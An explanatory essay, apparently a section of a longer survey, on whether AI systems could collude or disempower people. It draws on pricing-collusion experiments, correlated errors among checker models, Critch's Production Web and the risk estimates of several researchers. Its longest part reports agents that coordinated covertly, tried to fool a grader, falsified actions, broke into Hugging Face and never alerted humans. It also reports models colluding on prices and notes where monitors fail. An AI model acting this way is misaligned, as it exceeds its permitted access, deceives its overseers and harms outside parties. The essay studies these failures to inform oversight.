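One reader of Ruthenis's essay objects to the claim that all the systems would unite against people. The reader argues that some systems would probably be partly aligned with humanity and would form a coalition with people, while the misaligned ones would form a rival bloc out of necessity, much like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. The objection is reasonable, but it assumes that developers have partly solved alignment, and the result would still be a war between two groups of very powerful machines.

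Drexler and Ruthenis also describe different kinds of systems. Drexler's mostly answer questions, keep no memory from one problem to the next and communicate only through channels people have chosen. Ruthenis's can bargain freely and repeatedly. Companies could build either kind, but the agents of 2026 are more like Ruthenis's, because they often work for days, keep notes and share tools.

### What collusion requires

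Systems can collude only if they have some way to coordinate, something to gain, a reason to trust one another and a good chance of not being caught. People could try to remove any of these conditions.

| What collusion requires | What could prevent it | Why prevention may fail |
|---|---|---|
| A way to communicate, or at least to observe each other's actions | Narrow, recorded channels and no shared storage | Agents that work together need to exchange information |
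| A gain that the systems can share | Opposed objectives, and rewards for exposing others | Acting together may pay more than any reward |
| Trust that the others will keep the bargain | One-off tasks with no memory of earlier dealings | Copies of one model may predict each other well |
| Low risk of exposure | Many different checkers that can each alert a person | Similar checkers may miss the same problem or all stay silent |

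Drexler adds that designers should arrange the systems so that any plot would fail if a single one refused to join. They can also keep each system from learning which others are involved and what information those others have. He argues that most of these measures are good engineering anyway, since competing proposals and independent critics improve the work. Limits on communication may be the hardest to enforce, because systems might coordinate through messages that look innocent to human readers.

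A plot among AI systems is harder to keep secret when more of them are involved, especially if each decides independently whether to report it. If each has a 5 percent chance of reporting the plot, two systems would keep it secret 90 percent of the time, 20 would do so 36 percent of the time, and 50 would do so 8 percent of the time. But if the 50 are copies that all make the same decision, they would keep it secret 95 percent of the time, the same as a single system.

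### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

The best evidence from controlled experiments of collusion between AI systems comes from simulated markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple learning programs that set prices for competing firms. Each program could see the previous round's prices and tried to increase its own firm's profit. The programs could not send messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

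On a scale where 0 is the profit from normal competition and 100 is the profit of a monopoly, two firms reached about 85, three reached 64 and four reached 56. Adding competitors therefore weakened the collusion but didn't end it. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels keep their members from cutting prices.

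This makes Drexler's limits on communication less reassuring, because the programs got all the information they needed from the prices. But they took about 850,000 rounds on average to learn. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,000 years for that, so a real company would have to train its program in a simulation first, without knowing exactly how its rivals would behave.

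Language models need far less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, but the agents soon charged more than competitive prices, which benefited their owners at customers' expense. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war.

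Similar agents collude more easily than different ones. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that matched language models charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10 percent when some agents were less patient than others, and to 7 percent when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors or mixing language models with a different kind of learning program broke up the collusion. However, pairing a larger model with a smaller one made collusion more stable, because one led and the other followed. These results mostly support Drexler, although some differences between systems do not help prevent collusion.

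Models from different developers can also agree on prices openly, though one can still exploit the others. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs in early 2026, several models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices, and its competitors accepted and raised theirs. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and, when one of them ran short of stock, sold it goods at a large markup. Andon Labs had told the models to do whatever it took to make money, so the simulation does not show how they would behave under ordinary instructions.

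### Do different models make different mistakes?

Several systems can also fail to check one another without colluding, because they overlook the same things. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 percent of dangerous plans. If their mistakes are independent, one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5 percent of dangerous plans get past them all, 50 times as many.

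Today's models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

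*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. It also found that a model judging other models gives higher scores to those that resemble it. A company that uses a second AI system to check its first may therefore get less protection than it expects, particularly if it picks the best available model for both jobs.

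Because models share mistakes on exam questions, it is unsafe to estimate the chance that they would all miss an act of sabotage by multiplying their individual error rates, though the shared mistakes do not prove that they would all miss the same act. Drexler's proposal depends on real differences between the systems, and using models from different companies may not provide them.

### How 1,200 agents found one another

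Some of the most detailed evidence about unwanted cooperation comes from an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 agent transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research.

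The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular software flaw to obtain a hidden answer known as a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95 percent of the agents later involved in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

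All the agents could download software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. Other agents had already done this during training in May. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity late that month. The activity caused an outage in early July, but the people who handled it did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed.

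On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents worked out almost immediately how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about the test, and they believed that a grader would check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so they could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

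The agents organised themselves for this work. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. The agents also set up mailboxes, rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation.

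Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes pressed them to take part. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

### The attack and the damage

The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of earlier tests that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and shared them with the group. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the message board joined in, and about 700 took part overall. The attack had previously appeared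 to be the work of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained complete control of one. They obtained some private data and many credentials, including some for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset, and took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal, which they used as a base for the attack.

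Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. The company reports no effect on its customers' data or products, but its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

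### Why did no agent raise the alarm?

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. When one agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person. OpenAI reports that a few agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

But none of the agents told a human about the attack. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents noted that reporting was not their job, or that they had no way to do it, and did not look for one. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which was run by the agents carrying out the attack.

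If each of the 1,200 agents had acted independently, with only a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been less than one in 100,000. Their decisions were clearly not independent. They had similar training, read the same messages and often treated the group's participation as a reason to continue. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code, but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

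The refusals did not stop the attack either, because it did not need everyone's help. Drexler warns about this weakness when he says a plot should fail unless every participant cooperates. Having many agents gave no protection without a way to report wrongdoing and some agents inclined to use it.

### What remains disputed

The two accounts emphasize different motives for the agents. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions as a primary cause, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents were more interested in how the grader worked. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that about 60 were mainly interested in the grader and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators admit that these motives often overlapped, and OpenAI says that ideas about the grader kept many agents going. The difference matters for prevention because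 agents that only wanted answers might have stopped once they had them.

The origin of the cooperation is less certain. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The outside investigators could not test OpenAI's explanation because their agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

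It is also unclear how much the incident reveals about the products people use. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for the test. In a later evaluation, it found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings itself, after it knew what to look for.

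The investigation shows how difficult it can be to use AI to check AI. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had joined the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had deliberately falsified actions, apparently as small tests of ways to fool the grader. A model from another developer might have been a better investigator, as Naam's proposal implies, but it could have shared some of the same blind spots.

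### Copies or rivals?

All the agents came from one developer, and nearly all ran the same model. They had separate tasks but, unlike firms competing for a customer or armies competing for territory, they did not lose when another succeeded. The incident is therefore much better evidence about coordination among copies than about alliances between rivals. Because the agents acted together against their developer's intentions, it also fits the definition of single-system loss of control better than that of multi-agent risk, although people regained control.

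The agents were alike, communicated freely, dealt with each other repeatedly and could proceed without any that refused. Drexler says nearly all of these conditions make collusion easy, so the incident does not refute his argument that diverse and carefully separated systems could check one another. But it shows that similar agents can create some of these conditions even when their developer has tried to keep them apart.

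Rival systems would have more reason to betray each other, and the pricing experiments suggest that differences between them often make cooperation less stable. But a company that bought all its agents from one supplier would have a group much like OpenAI's. Two competing companies might even create such a group without knowing it, if both used agents built on the same model. Their agents would then have opposing instructions but similar habits. Neither the Hugging Face incident nor the pricing studies show which would matter more when the stakes were high.

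## Could competition leave people powerless even if no AI rebels?

People could lose control without a war, a plot or a takeover. Companies and governments might hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better, or because their rivals have already done so. Each step could be legal, profitable and popular. Researchers disagree about whether this could leave people powerless even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, or only if some of the systems were misaligned.

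### The Production Web

The best-known story of this kind is Critch's "Production Web", from the 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which also contains the Flash War.

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into an assistant for managers that studies a firm's cash flow, messages and office relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

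The most automated firms make deals faster than the others and begin to trade mainly among themselves. They include property, construction and utility companies, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without input from firms outside the group. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

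People are now richer than ever because the firms sell them goods at very low prices. This also makes the firms hard to restrain, since competition law relies heavily on whether consumers are worse off, and these consumers seem to be doing well. The firms also abandon banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content.

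By the time people realise that the firms are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity dies out, and no single company or AI system is mainly responsible.

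In another of Critch's versions, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks survive by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must relax theirs too or lose importance. Frightened citizens ask for a shutdown, but to carry it out, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, automation begins with trading programs for a new digital currency and extends to factories that build other factories in about a year.

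All versions assume that automated firms quickly beat the rest. One reader of the essay objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against a firm that replaces its staff. Both would slow the process and give governments more time to react, but neither would necessarily reverse it.

### Why removing one company may not help

Like the Flash War, the Production Web is what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, because the outcome hardly depends on who carries out each step. The outcome is much the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether the firms bypass the banks or the banks automate.

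Critch thinks such a process usually contains a control loop, a mechanism that pushes things back on course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold for any reason. Competition has a similar effect in the Production Web. Suppose ten automated firms share a market, and one of them brings back its human managers. Its decisions become slower and its costs rise, so the other nine take its customers. A few months later, the market is as automated as before.

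The result would be much the same if a regulator closed that firm, or if its engineers aligned its AI so well with humanity that it refused to cut people out of decisions. Either way, the other nine would take over the business. Aligning or shutting down one participant fails here, however well it is done. Changing one participant's behaviour may even be harder than changing the whole group's. In Critch's example of the friends walking to a restaurant, persuading all of them to eat somewhere else is sometimes easier than persuading one to leave the others.

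One can describe the disaster as the combined work of many agents or as the result of competitive pressure to produce. Critch considers both descriptions correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. He also thinks some robust processes are good. Organisations that rarely have serious accidents, for example, have routines that keep working when staff come and go.

### What the economy has needed from people

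The Production Web does not explain why economies and governments, which have served people reasonably well for a long time, would stop doing so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these institutions served people partly because they depended on people. Citizens influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because institutions need their work, money and cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

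People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the buyer's own job pays for it. If AI did all this work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and companies would have less reason to make what former workers wanted.

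Earlier machines also replaced workers, but each took over a narrow range of tasks, and people could move into more complex ones. AI might learn those too. The expectation alone could speed up the change. A student who thinks software will soon do all accounting may not train as an accountant, and firms that then cannot find accountants will buy the software.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy world, because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The change might begin with people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents.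 If such teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less well, people could lose influence while still employed.

Employment figures for 2026 show no general collapse in demand for human work. This is some evidence that AI has not yet made most workers unnecessary, but little evidence about whether it eventually will. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so the labour market could look healthy whether or not people were heading for disempowerment. Layoffs attributed to AI are also an unreliable guide, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, or stop hiring because of AI without announcing it. Most importantly, job counts do not measure who makes the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of economic output and the proportion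 of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### What culture and governments have needed

Ideas, stories and customs have always needed people to pass them on. This roughly limited how harmful they could become, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without a healthy community of human believers.

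Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example: "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, though it did little damage.

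AI could also change culture by being pleasant company. An AI companion can offer nearly unlimited patience, which few friends can. A person might reasonably prefer it for advice, news or romance. If most people did, AI systems would have great influence over what people believed, even though each of those people had chosen them freely.

Governments have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that wants a productive population has reason to educate it, and one that needs an army cannot treat the soldiers' families too badly. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may decline to enforce a cruel rule. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police. AI could remove these limits on government power by generating most tax revenue, processing most paperwork and detecting unrest before it becomes a protest. Citizens might still have the right to vote, but their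 government would lose much less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues draw a comparison with the "rentier state", whose income comes largely from oil or another resource instead of its citizens' work. Such states often have weaker democratic institutions, because rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without bargaining with taxpayers.

### How a loss in one place weakens the others

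Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these institutions have on one another can do harm, even though it might also keep them in line. Voters could make the government intervene if companies abandoned their workers, but companies can also influence voters and the government. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway lawmakers and public opinion, and firms that profit from AI would have reason to do the same.

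A remedy for one loss of power can also cause another. Suppose AI has replaced most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs their taxes. This weakens their position as citizens. Similarly, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI media would have considerable power over what they read.

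International competition discourages countries from limiting their use of AI, because a country that kept people in charge of important decisions might grow more slowly than its neighbours. If enough countries responded by handing those decisions to AI, the strongest economies would be those in which people had the least influence. This could happen without AI systems planning anything together, because companies, governments and individuals would all have their own reasons for using more AI.

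These arguments describe the direction of the incentives but do not measure their strength. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crisis, a war or a popular movement against automation could interrupt it. The gradual pace also gives people more chances to notice and object than a sudden takeover would.

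### Does competition favour selfish AI?

So far the AI systems in question have only done what somebody asked. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would also change what the systems are like. Natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which involves biology:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- New versions resemble earlier ones.
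- Some variants spread more than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Web browsers changed this way within a few decades. Internet Explorer once dominated the market but lost its users to faster rivals, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus some profitable ones that the first must refuse. If nobody catches it, its company grows and others copy the agent. On this view, it is not enough for some developers to build well-behaved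 AI, because less scrupulous developers would outcompete them.

Selection could also work quickly, because an AI system could produce modified copies of itself in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades. Systems that made themselves hard to remove, by becoming essential to a power grid or a bank, would tend to remain in use.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that the conclusion follows. They compare it to the breeding of domestic animals, where farmers choose which animals reproduce and have often produced docile ones. If buyers want obedient and harmless AI, even ruthless competition between sellers may produce it. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers plan ahead, redesign whole systems at once and borrow ideas from competitors.

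Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If very capable AI systems went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision, selection could favour those best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Much therefore depends on who does the selecting and what they can see. For example, a salesman's lies can be harder for a customer to detect than a bull's aggression is for a farmer.

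### Models that competed for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when an audience does the selecting, using two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model produced competing messages. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini, each with a different biography, chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of these people chose. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each simulated person thought of the messages. They used 1,024 products, 1,024 candidates and 1,024 articles for training, and the same number of new ones for testing. GPT-4o checked the messages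 for various harms.

The table gives the results of text feedback. The gain is the trained model's success rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. The other figures are the share of messages containing each harm, before and after training.

| Task and harm | Qwen's gain | Qwen's harmful messages | Llama's gain | Llama's harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
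| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. After training, a model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. A post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the reported figure was at least 78.

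The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation, is a rise from under 2 percent of posts to just under 5 percent. Their abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. Qwen, trained by the other method, gained only 2.4 points. And winning does not always explain the harm. With that same method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half while its sales hardly improved.

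The results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose by almost a fifth on average. But disinformation about elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), almost exactly the success rate in the simulation. However, real customers can return a product and leave a bad review, and the models in the experiment had no such feedback to learn from.

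This is fairly good evidence for one part of Hendrycks's argument, that selection for success can produce dishonesty that no one intended. The experiment did not examine whether selection also produces a drive to gain power or avoid shutdown. It also supports Boudry and Friederich in one respect, because a supervisor can intervene in the selection. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model to win votes, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it concerned elections. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention.

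### Would a firm run by aligned AI abandon its owners?

Christiano raised the most important objection to the Production Web in the discussion under Critch's essay. He asked why any company would try to maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. Such a company would also automate, trade and grow quickly, but only to give its shareholders something they wanted. Shareholders need oxygen, so if it were running out, an aligned AI would put as much effort into securing it as other systems put into building factories, and it would warn the board long before that.

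Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Otherwise, he argued, the same reasoning should apply to people who trade with each other, but people mostly use what they produce to get things they want.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might meet its AI chief executive every week to correct misunderstandings. Because the meetings slow the company down and its rivals have already given theirs up, the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. Even if the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board does the same while wishing that the others would stop. Each AI has followed its instructions, but all the companies drift away from what people value.

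Critch adds that small errors can accumulate. Something that works 99.99 percent of the time will almost certainly fail at least once in a million tries. But this matters only if nobody corrects the errors along the way, which is why the cancelled meetings are important to the story.

Christiano did not accept that such an AI was nearly aligned. To him, a system that satisfies its owner from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants was "a paradigm example of being misaligned". If people can stay in control of an AI only by checking on it so often that it becomes useless, its developers have not solved the alignment problem.

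Part of this dispute is about words, but another participant raised the practical question of how much work it would take to correct the AI. If a few people could do it in a couple of days, the AI's flaws were minor and the boards' real failure was to skip the meetings under competitive pressure. If correcting the system took as much work as training it, the flaws were serious from the start. The answer may change as AI systems become more capable and their decisions harder to follow.

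Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the Production Web story would not be very plausible unless AI was misaligned and companies and governments also failed to coordinate. Critch agreed. The story is therefore a weaker example of harm from perfectly obedient AI than it first appears, but it still illustrates well how competition could make imperfect alignment much more dangerous.

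### How large is the advantage of ignoring people?

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting human values. Christiano thought the gain would be tiny, because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a very small share of a hugely productive economy. He gave the example of an owner who saves 95 percent while everyone else saves 99 percent. By the time the economy is 10,000 times larger, this owner's share of it has fallen by about half, but the owner is still thousands of times richer than before and has spent five times as large a share on other things as everyone else has.

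Critch, who considered a many-sided race to the bottom more likely than a takeover by one system, thought the early advantage could be larger. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a business subculture that cares only about efficiency and makes its host more productive. The other feels threatened and allows a similar subculture to grow. Each step is too small to alarm anyone. Critch expected the two subcultures to cooperate well, because both have simple aims, and eventually to overwhelm the cultures that tolerated them.

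Christiano asked for a concrete example of that cooperation. He objected that an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so selection should work against it. Critch replied that highly automated firms could negotiate deals that benefited both sides, but he did not provide a detailed case. The objection is strong, because a shared, ruthless pursuit of profit is unlikely to lead competing firms to make sacrifices for each other.

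Carl Shulman, who wrote *Racing to the Precipice* with Armstrong and Bostrom, added that governments would intervene. The United States and China regulate companies, and sometimes go to war, for reasons far less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they and everyone else were going to die. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they would be powerful enough to impose their agreement. Shulman admitted that two such countries might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he thought that reasonably well-aligned AI would remove most of the danger.

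### Would shares and votes protect people who no longer work?

Christiano's objection concerns shareholders, and many people own no shares. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. AI then makes the economy ten times larger and replaces all the workers, so income from capital grows 25-fold, from 40 to 1,000. A family that used to get 90% of its income from wages and 10% from shares now receives 2.5 times its old income, if its shares have kept pace with the average. A family that lived entirely on wages receives nothing, even if every AI is perfectly aligned with its owner.

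The first family's position may not be secure either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's observation that owning capital does not guarantee that people keep power when an economy is growing rapidly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs who invested in newer things. Families with ordinary savings might likewise be unable to buy shares in the most profitable AI companies. Still, many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they can become poor.

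Owning shares also protects people only as long as the state enforces their rights as owners. A retired shareholder cannot personally stop a company from withholding dividends and has to rely on courts and, ultimately, the police.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of company for AI agents, responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners have great political influence even though they have stopped working. But they live in countries where other people work, pay taxes and serve in the police, and where most workers expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows how pensioners would fare if no citizen worked, paid taxes or served in the police.

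*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the use of AI, is less confident that votes would protect people. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would lose much of its reason to look after its citizens, as some oil-rich governments have. The paper recommends introducing such taxes before that reason disappears. Its evidence is mixed. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets a large income from something other than its citizens' work. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes, so Norway has not faced the full problem.

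Handing a decision to a machine doesn't always mean losing power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals and rules. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. For example, a parliament might still be entitled to dismiss the AI that runs its tax office, but if no person or other system could collect the taxes, it would have little practical choice but to keep the AI.

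## Why do some researchers think loss of control is likely?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will escape human control or destroy humanity range from well under 1 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to align, but much of it arises because people are answering different questions. Estimates may cover the next 12 months or the rest of the century, and some are for human extinction while others include outcomes in which people may survive with AI systems in charge. Some researchers give a figure only on the assumption that developers keep racing each other.

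### The high estimates

In September 2026, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In November he told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also saw about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his message as a 50 percent chance of disaster if people press ahead as fast as they can. That figure may be so much higher because it has no deadline.

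Christiano does not think that a superintelligence would inevitably take over. If a takeover within a year would require superintelligence, a 10 percent risk of takeover and a 33 percent chance of superintelligence imply about a 30 percent chance that a superintelligence would take over in that time. The implied chance is somewhat higher if nobody slows down, because his takeover estimate for that case is above 10 percent.

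Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, sees at least a 10 percent chance that AI could lead to human extinction and calls this "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *Who Can Say No?* (2026) stresses that such warnings now come from people inside the companies.

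Others think the risk is much higher. The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic warned in November of a 50 percent risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). The newspaper mentions threats to survival, infrastructure and livelihoods, so "risk to humanity" could mean several things. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark estimated a more than 90 percent chance that a race to superhuman AI ends in people losing control of the Earth. The same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are nearly certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they do not claim to know when someone will build it.

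Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, gave dates for AI progress in Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). These dates are relevant to the risk estimates because the risk depends heavily on timing.

| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
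| Christiano | AI takeover | One year from November 2026 | Full speed, without precautions that cause much delay | Significantly above 10% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence exists | One year from November 2026 | No slowdown | About 33% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | None | Above 10% |
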